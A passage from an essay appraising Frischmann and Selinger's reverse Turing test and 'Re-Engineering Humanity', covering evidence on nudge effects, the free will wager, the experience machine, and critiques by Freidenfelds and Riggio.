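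I think the answer depends on whether the person could decide equally well without the nudges. A worker who has learned to weigh probabilities can do so, but one who has only accepted a good default may not be able to. Both could look like machines to an observer inside the workplace. The experimenter could tell them apart only by taking away the nudges, as with Alice's chatbot.

### How strongly nudges work

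The thought experiment assumes that nudges are powerful, which recent evidence puts in doubt. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, reviews the dispute over a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, who combined more than 440 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would score higher than about 67 per cent of people who weren't nudged. But researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and several critics argued that the average almost disappears once this is properly corrected for.

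Dung also cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos that avoids the problem. They had the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points in the units' 126 trials, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals.

Later reviews also find small average effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of interventions that included incentives as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after they adjusted for publication bias. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 results and estimated an average effect of zero, but only 11 of those results concerned nudges, too few to determine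 whether nudges worked.

An average near zero doesn't mean that every nudge fails. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the critics of Mertens and colleagues paid too little attention to how much effects vary. In the critics' own models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But any spread of effects around zero has a positive half, so these averages are less encouraging than they sound. Replication Index's better argument is that the data can't show why 91 per cent of the published results are positive. Researchers may have left many failures unpublished, as the critics' models assume, or nudges may rarely backfire.

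In *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude that a nudge can work very well in some conditions and do nothing or backfire in others, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. This variation is an obstacle for anyone designing a nudged workplace, and a government using nudges couldn't make workers choose like machines across a whole battery of problems.

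The moral objections to nudging may still hold even if nudges have little effect. Dung argues that if a nudge is wrong because people can't see it, it stays about as wrong when it hardly works, while its benefits shrink. Frischmann's worry about people becoming machine-like depends more on the evidence, since a nudge that doesn't affect people can't reshape them. But most of these studies were designed to measure whether people did what the nudge was meant to make them do, not whether years of nudging change what people believe or can do for themselves.

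### Clicking "I agree"

Frischmann and Selinger's most familiar example is the button that accepts a website's terms of use. They call clicking it without reading the terms "completely rational", because the user can't change them and would waste time reading them. They believe that people faced with the button would routinely pass the rationality test. Frischmann (2016), in *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off*, cites a study in which only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

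Yet Frischmann and Selinger's 2020 article *Reversing Turing* says that the same system makes people behave "robotically, and arguably without common sense". A single click would then be evidence of passing both tests. The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a choice can be the best one available even if the person made it without thinking. But common sense as Erion defines it seems to include knowing that reading forty pages of unchangeable terms is pointless. If clicking is as rational as the book says, it is poor evidence that people lack common sense.

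A click is also weak evidence of a pass on the rationality test. Almost anyone would take free money, and so would a simple machine, but this doesn't make people machine-like. The perfect rationality detector was supposed to drop questions that humans and machines answer in the same way, so it would drop the "I agree" button. Frischmann is concerned with how people reach the decision. In *Electronic contracting and the illusion of consent* (2022) he writes that the interface nudges people to behave "automatically, without thinking, like simple machines". An observer who sees only the click can't tell whether the user thought about it. Asking the user may not help, because the design, as Frischmann points out, may make people feel that they have deliberated.

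Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge in the book that they had "yet to run this experiment formally". Frischmann wrote in 2016 that the larger claim, that the clicking habit follows people into the rest of life, rested on anecdote and informal surveys of students and audiences. The software study doesn't test that claim, since it shows how rarely people open the terms, not how clicking affects them. An experimenter could have some people accept dozens of online agreements and others none, then give everyone a short paper contract with an obviously bad clause and the chance to strike it out. If the first group signed without objecting more often, the habit would have carried over, at least for a while.

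### A fitness tracker and a news feed

Frischmann ended his 2014 paper with two true stories. In one, his son came home from first grade delighted that the school had picked him to wear an activity watch. According to a letter, selected pupils were to wear the watches for nine days, even in bed and in the shower. It didn't mention opting out. Frischmann refused to let his son take part and wrote to the superintendent about a "child surveillance program", a phrase nobody there had used before. By the book's account, very little changed, and people seemed to think better disclosure and consent would fix everything.

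The watch was a nudge, since it gave families information and left them to decide how much exercise to take. But a parent who wanted to opt out had to disappoint an excited child and explain the decision to the school. Frischmann worried most that the programme would teach a generation of children to accept being monitored all day and night. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that the children became more accepting. None of his four tests would detect such a change, because a child who is used to surveillance could be as bad at arithmetic and as inconsistent about gambles as before.

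The other story concerns an experiment by researchers at Facebook and Cornell University, published in June 2014. They altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, showing some of them fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People's own posts became more positive or more negative in line with the balance in their feeds. Those who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind wrote less emotionally over the following days.

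The researchers reported an effect size of d = 0.001, a thousandth of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, the average person in one group would be above about 50.04 per cent of the other, instead of 50 per cent. They argued that the effect still mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But a large total doesn't mean any one person changed much, and the study measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt.

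Most of the public debate over Facebook's experiment was about consent and ethical review, but Frischmann was more interested in what the company might do with the technique. He asks whether people would act like machines if Facebook used it to stop emotions from interfering with their rational decisions. They might well pass the rationality test, but the experiment came nowhere near giving Facebook that kind of control.

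Frischmann treats the two stories as steps towards dehumanisation, which assumes that more steps will follow in the same direction. The school could have stopped after nine days, or used the watches to teach the children about privacy, as he suggested to its lawyer.

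## Judging whether something has been lost, and what critics object

Frischmann can't say whether schoolchildren lose anything by wearing activity watches without some idea of what they have to lose. The same difficulty arises after every pass on a reverse Turing test, because step two requires someone to judge whether the environment is bad for the people in it. Frischmann and Selinger judge this largely by free will, which they define as a person's "situated capability" to reflect on and determine their beliefs, preferences, values and intentions. On this definition, people can have more or less free will, depending partly on their surroundings.

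They apply this standard to Oral Roberts University, which required students to buy Fitbits for physical education and could base up to 20 per cent of the grade on tracked activity. A civil liberties group saw no privacy problem as long as the devices didn't record location. Frischmann and Selinger were more interested in the paper exercise records that the Fitbits replaced. A student who has jogged for 21 minutes and has to write it down can put 21, round it down to 20, or claim 25 or even 30. Frischmann and Selinger concede that some students will lie, but they think that deciding how to present yourself to others is a basic part of human life. The Fitbit makes that decision unnecessary. This loss is plausible but small, and the four tests would miss it, just as they would miss children getting used to surveillance.

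### Determinism by nature and by design

A much older threat to free will is that the state of the world at one moment and the laws of nature may together fix everything that happens afterwards, including every human decision. Frischmann and Selinger call this natural determinism and distinguish it from engineered determinism, in which people build a world that determines in advance what its inhabitants will do.

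Natural determinism, if true, applies everywhere and nobody can change it. Engineered determinism is built by people, and it can cover anything from a small part of someone's life to nearly all of it. Frischmann and Selinger's *Utopia?* (2016) describes it as a path that society could still leave, even by reversing course completely. Someone who believes that physics determines every choice can therefore still object to a company determining them.

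### The free will wager

Frischmann and Selinger don't try to prove that people have free will. They propose a bet: people should live and organise society as if free will exists and matters, because it has such a fundamental role in civilisation and in ideas of moral responsibility. They compare this with the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is the better bet, since a believer gains enormously if God exists and loses little otherwise. Laid out in Pascal's way, the free will wager has four possible outcomes:

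| | People have free will | People don't have free will |
|---|---|---|
| Society acts as if they do | It protects something valuable | It goes to some trouble over an illusion |
| Society acts as if they don't | It may build a world that takes free will away | It loses nothing |

The bet is attractive if wrongly believing in free will does little harm, but the harm may be large. A society that believes in free will also blames and punishes people. If they have no free will, it makes them suffer for things they couldn't help. Danaher, who interviewed both authors for the podcast episode *Re-engineering Humanity with Frischmann and Selinger*, called the bet a highlight of the conversation. His notes link to an essay by the philosopher Gregg Caruso, described in its title as "an argument for optimism" about free will scepticism. The best reply is probably that society can make the bet in some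 areas and not others. For example, a legislature could stop smart devices from making people's decisions for them and still shorten prison sentences.

Frischmann and Selinger (2020), in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, use the wager to interpret a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would plug into an "experience machine" that could simulate any life they wanted. Frischmann and Selinger worry that the promise of perfect happiness distorts the answers, so they suppose that life on the machine would feel the same as life off it. Someone who cares only about how life feels should then be willing to let a coin toss decide between the two. They suspect that most people would refuse, because people value free will "or, at least, the illusion of free will". That last phrase weakens the argument, because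 the machine supplies the illusion too, and anyone who valued only the illusion would have no reason to refuse the coin toss.

They then reverse the case. You learn that you are already on the machine, and you have one chance to unplug and live an identical life outside. Frischmann and Selinger predict that most people would stay. Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, would explain both this choice and the refusal to plug in. Frischmann and Selinger prefer to say that people bet on free will both times, since someone told that their whole life is a simulation will go on believing that it isn't. This is possible, but status quo bias is the simpler explanation, because theirs requires people to accept the story when they are off the machine and reject it when they are on it.

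### Could anyone test for free will?

None of the four tests in Frischmann's 2014 abstract concerned free will. The book adds some that do, which look at regret and at whether people determine their own beliefs and intentions. Regret is a natural thing to look for because a person can feel bad for years about losing a sensible bet, while a simple machine that picks the option with the highest expected utility has no reason to regret its choice.

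An experimenter could ask people whether they regret a choice, or whether they would make it again after hearing the case against it. The experimenter would learn something about how people relate to their decisions, but not whether they have free will. A shop could make customers regret a choice by telling them that an offer has just expired. Someone could also calmly endorse a belief that came entirely from advertising. And as Frischmann wrote in his 2016 article, people inside an engineered environment aren't reliable judges of whether they decided for themselves.

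The book's tests can therefore give reasons to suspect that something has been lost, but they can't settle whether it has. The book's argument depends mostly on the wager, because it gives people a reason to protect free will even if nobody can detect it.

### Two freedoms

Frischmann and Selinger conclude that people need two related freedoms. The first, the "freedom to be off", is freedom from programming, conditioning and control that other people have engineered, and is mainly about being able to get away. The second, freedom from engineered determinism, is free will together with practical agency, the ability to act on one's own decisions. An office worker who can leave her phone in a drawer all weekend has the first freedom, but she may still have little say over her working day.

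In his 2016 article, Frischmann insists that people must reasonably be able to exercise the freedom to be off, at least for some meaningful part of their lives. A legal right to refuse wouldn't be enough, because the choice not to own a smartphone means little to someone whose bank, employer and bus company all require an app. He calls this a constitutional issue with a small "c", meaning it concerns the legal theories, norms and customs that make up a society's fundamental law, rather than a specific written constitution.

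Frischmann described a more modest version of the ideal to Nextgov, saying that he has "some range of choice" in being the author of his own life. This version allows for the influence that parents, schools and advertisers have on everyone, but it doesn't specify how much influence is too much.

### Freedom for people who don't want it

Some people might happily give up both freedoms for a more comfortable life. Frischmann and Selinger say they accept different views of the good life, so they need to explain why their preference for free will should limit what everyone else can build.

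Their answer starts from another thought experiment, the "Experience Machine n.0", where "n" stands for a future version number. This machine has no plug and consists of sensors and automated systems across the whole planet, which give everybody the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. Frischmann and Selinger point out that the way to do this at the lowest social cost may be to lower people's expectations until almost anything satisfies them. The machine might instead produce a world of happy sages, if educated pleasures turned out to be worth their social cost, but in both cases it would determine what people enjoy.

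Frischmann and Selinger put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, who answered after some thought that he was "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to rank optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, above democracy. They take the answer seriously, but they think building the machine would amount to forcing everyone to plug in. Their pluralism would therefore presumably let a hedonist plug into Nozick's machine, but it wouldn't let her build a world that nobody else could leave.

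Frischmann and Selinger would oppose the machine even if most people voted for it. They argue that respecting people's choices makes sense only if those people have free will, and that people who have it shouldn't deny it to later generations. This is a good argument against binding people who aren't born yet, but it also means overruling a majority on a question where thoughtful people disagree. They admit that liberalism and paternalism clash here. In a footnote, they also concede that the choice "might be very difficult" if the only alternative were the world as it is now, with all its misery, but they reply that people can build better worlds than either.

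People's dislike of the machine could be a product of engineering, since earlier generations shaped the values of this one. Frischmann and Selinger accept this, but say that people still have to decide what to build. They are right, but they can't then defend free will just by pointing out that people happen to value it.

### The smart kitchen

The historian Lara Freidenfelds, a friend of Frischmann's who had discussed the ideas with him since he began his research, reviewed the book for Nursing Clio in *Are Our Smart Devices Turning Us into Dumb Humans?*. She called the reverse Turing test "ingenious" and agreed with Frischmann and Selinger's broad concerns. But she was annoyed by their warning that if people come to want smart kitchens, they may stop learning to cook, and families may lose the personal touches of their favourite cooks.

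Freidenfelds joked in reply that women had apparently spent centuries hogging all this self-cultivation and depriving men of it. The serious objection is that an observer who tests one innovation at a time can only allow it or resist it, and resisting it preserves the existing division of labour. The test also leaves out what the cook would do with the time saved. Freidenfelds gave up her choir when graduate school became intense, and says she would have kept singing if she had owned a smart kitchen and a self-cleaning bathroom.

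Freidenfelds proposes applying the test to all daily activities, whether or not they involve technology, and to all the alternatives a person realistically has. A single mother with two jobs might put her children in front of the television while she frantically cooks a homemade meal, or she might microwave something and sit down with them. Freidenfelds thinks there could be much more humanity in the microwave dinner. Her proposal could also reveal machine-like behavior in old routines that nobody suspects, and she hopes it would persuade more men to try cooking.

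A comment below the review extends the point to disability. Glasses that whisper acquaintances' names might dehumanise someone who can't be bothered to pay attention to people, but they could do the opposite for someone with Alzheimer's disease or face blindness.

Frischmann and Selinger have a partial defence, because they argue at length against judging innovations one at a time and do compare alternatives in the Fitbit case. They also admit in their introduction that they are white, middle-aged and financially secure, and that they say little about how resources and opportunities differ between people. Freidenfelds herself partly supports them, agreeing that saved time often goes elsewhere. In the early twentieth century, employers used efficiency measures mainly to get more work out of people, and she thinks today's companies channel the time they save us into Facebook. By that reasoning,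 a smart kitchen might not have given her time to return to the choir.

Even so, Freidenfelds's proposal improves the test. Comparing a smart kitchen with an idealised home cook shows little about what a particular family would lose. But the answer will vary between households, and a government has to make one rule for all of them. She accepts that some of these decisions have to be communal but doesn't say how to combine the results.

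### Is the slope really slippery?

Frischmann and Selinger's larger warning depends on many small steps adding up. The philosopher Adam Riggio objects to this in *Humanity's Halting Problem* (2018). He notes that the phrase "this slippery slope that we are on" appears at least four times in the book's conclusion, and that logic textbooks treat the slippery slope as a fallacy because it conflates distinct actions. He also thinks the image is politically unhelpful because people on a slope simply fall, which hides both their ability to resist and the companies that profit. Riggio prefers to speak of a "path of least resistance", which businesses build because people naturally avoid effort.

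Frischmann and Selinger answer the charge of fallacy in their book. They agree that many slippery-slope arguments are bad, and say that a good one must specify a plausible mechanism for each slip and explain why it deserves attention. Their main example is satellite navigation. They think people would have been much slower to accept apps that show friends where they are if such apps had been the first commercial use of GPS. Car navigation came first and got people used to devices that track their location. Frischmann and Selinger also imagine a school where each upgrade makes the next one easier to accept. After using activity watches for a few years, the school board proposes sensors to monitor pupils' brains for attentiveness.

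This is a reasonable mechanism, and Riggio's path of least resistance would fit into it well. But such a sequence is much easier to find afterwards than to predict. People had grown used to carrying cameras in their phones, and most of them still didn't want Google Glass, which put a camera on the wearer's face. Another of the book's reviewers complained that Frischmann and Selinger mention people's basic resistance to manipulation without developing the point, and that they don't engage with existing research on the effects of internet use. Their warning would have been more useful if they had explained why accepting one technology sometimes doesn't lead people to accept the next.

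Riggio's complaint about hidden companies is less fair. Frischmann and Selinger name plenty of companies, but they don't blame them alone, because people also choose these devices and give them to their children. They compare the situation to herders who ruin a shared pasture because each sensibly adds one more sheep. If that is right, exposing the companies would solve only part of the problem.

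Ignas Kalpokas, who reviewed the book for the LSE blog, was more persuaded. He thought the authors did "a very good job" of supporting their claims with examples from homes, schools and workplaces, and he valued the book most for making familiar gadgets seem strange again. His main criticism was that their call for a "new humanism" remained abstract, and he suggested that posthumanist philosophers might offer better strategies.

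Frischmann and Selinger explain their view most fully in the 2020 chapter, which adapts part of the book. They separate being human from what matters about being human, and treat humanity as a set of ideals and abilities that each generation inherits and has a duty to pass on. In their view, a slave is always a human being who deserves respect, but slavery can still take away the slave's share in humanity. They can therefore say that technology dehumanises people without claiming that it turns them into something else. But they go further when they write that people in a fully engineered world would have "a thin normative status as human beings". It is hard to see how someone's status could be thin if they deserve the same respect as everyone else.

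Kalpokas has a point, because the chapter mostly offers questions, such as what sort of people we aspire to be. Frischmann and Selinger let societies answer them differently, within limits such as human rights. That suits their pluralism but gives an observer in step two little help with borderline cases. Another reviewer noticed that religion is missing from the book, and wondered whether human values are more at risk when there is less of it. Religious days of rest are a precedent for the freedom to be off, and they work partly because a whole community stops at once.

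### Adding friction

Most of Frischmann and Selinger's practical proposals would make technology slower or less connected. They think household devices shouldn't communicate with anything by default and should be only as smart as their job requires. Anyone who wants an exception would have to justify it. A basement water sensor would qualify because it is useless unless it can send a message. It could even call a repair service by itself if the homeowner had actively chosen this.

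For online contracts, they suggest "speed bumps" that interrupt the automatic click. Riggio expects these to fail because users will resist anything that slows them down. He is much keener on their proposals to replace the mass of separate contracts with a general agreement between individuals and the big internet companies, and to stop contracts from benefiting third parties. He believes the second would outlaw data mining and make the business models of Facebook and Google effectively illegal. He complains that such radical proposals get only a few pages.

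Freidenfelds has a different worry, that friction slows change and so tends to preserve the current social order, which works much better for some people than for others. An extra minute on every form also matters more to a mother with two jobs than to someone with a free afternoon. But the friction doesn't have to fall on users. The book mentions a Samsung privacy notice warning that a voice-controlled television might send private conversations to a third party. A rule against passing on such recordings would inconvenience the manufacturer without taking any of the viewer's time.

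After the book came out, Frischmann and Selinger wrote in *Reversing Turing* that there was still no established framework for assessing these effects, and called for "a new test of humanity lost". Speed bumps would be a good subject for such a test. If people learn to click through the delay as automatically as they once clicked "I agree", they will spend longer on each contract without thinking about it any more than before. An experimenter could check whether this had happened by asking them afterwards what they had agreed to.
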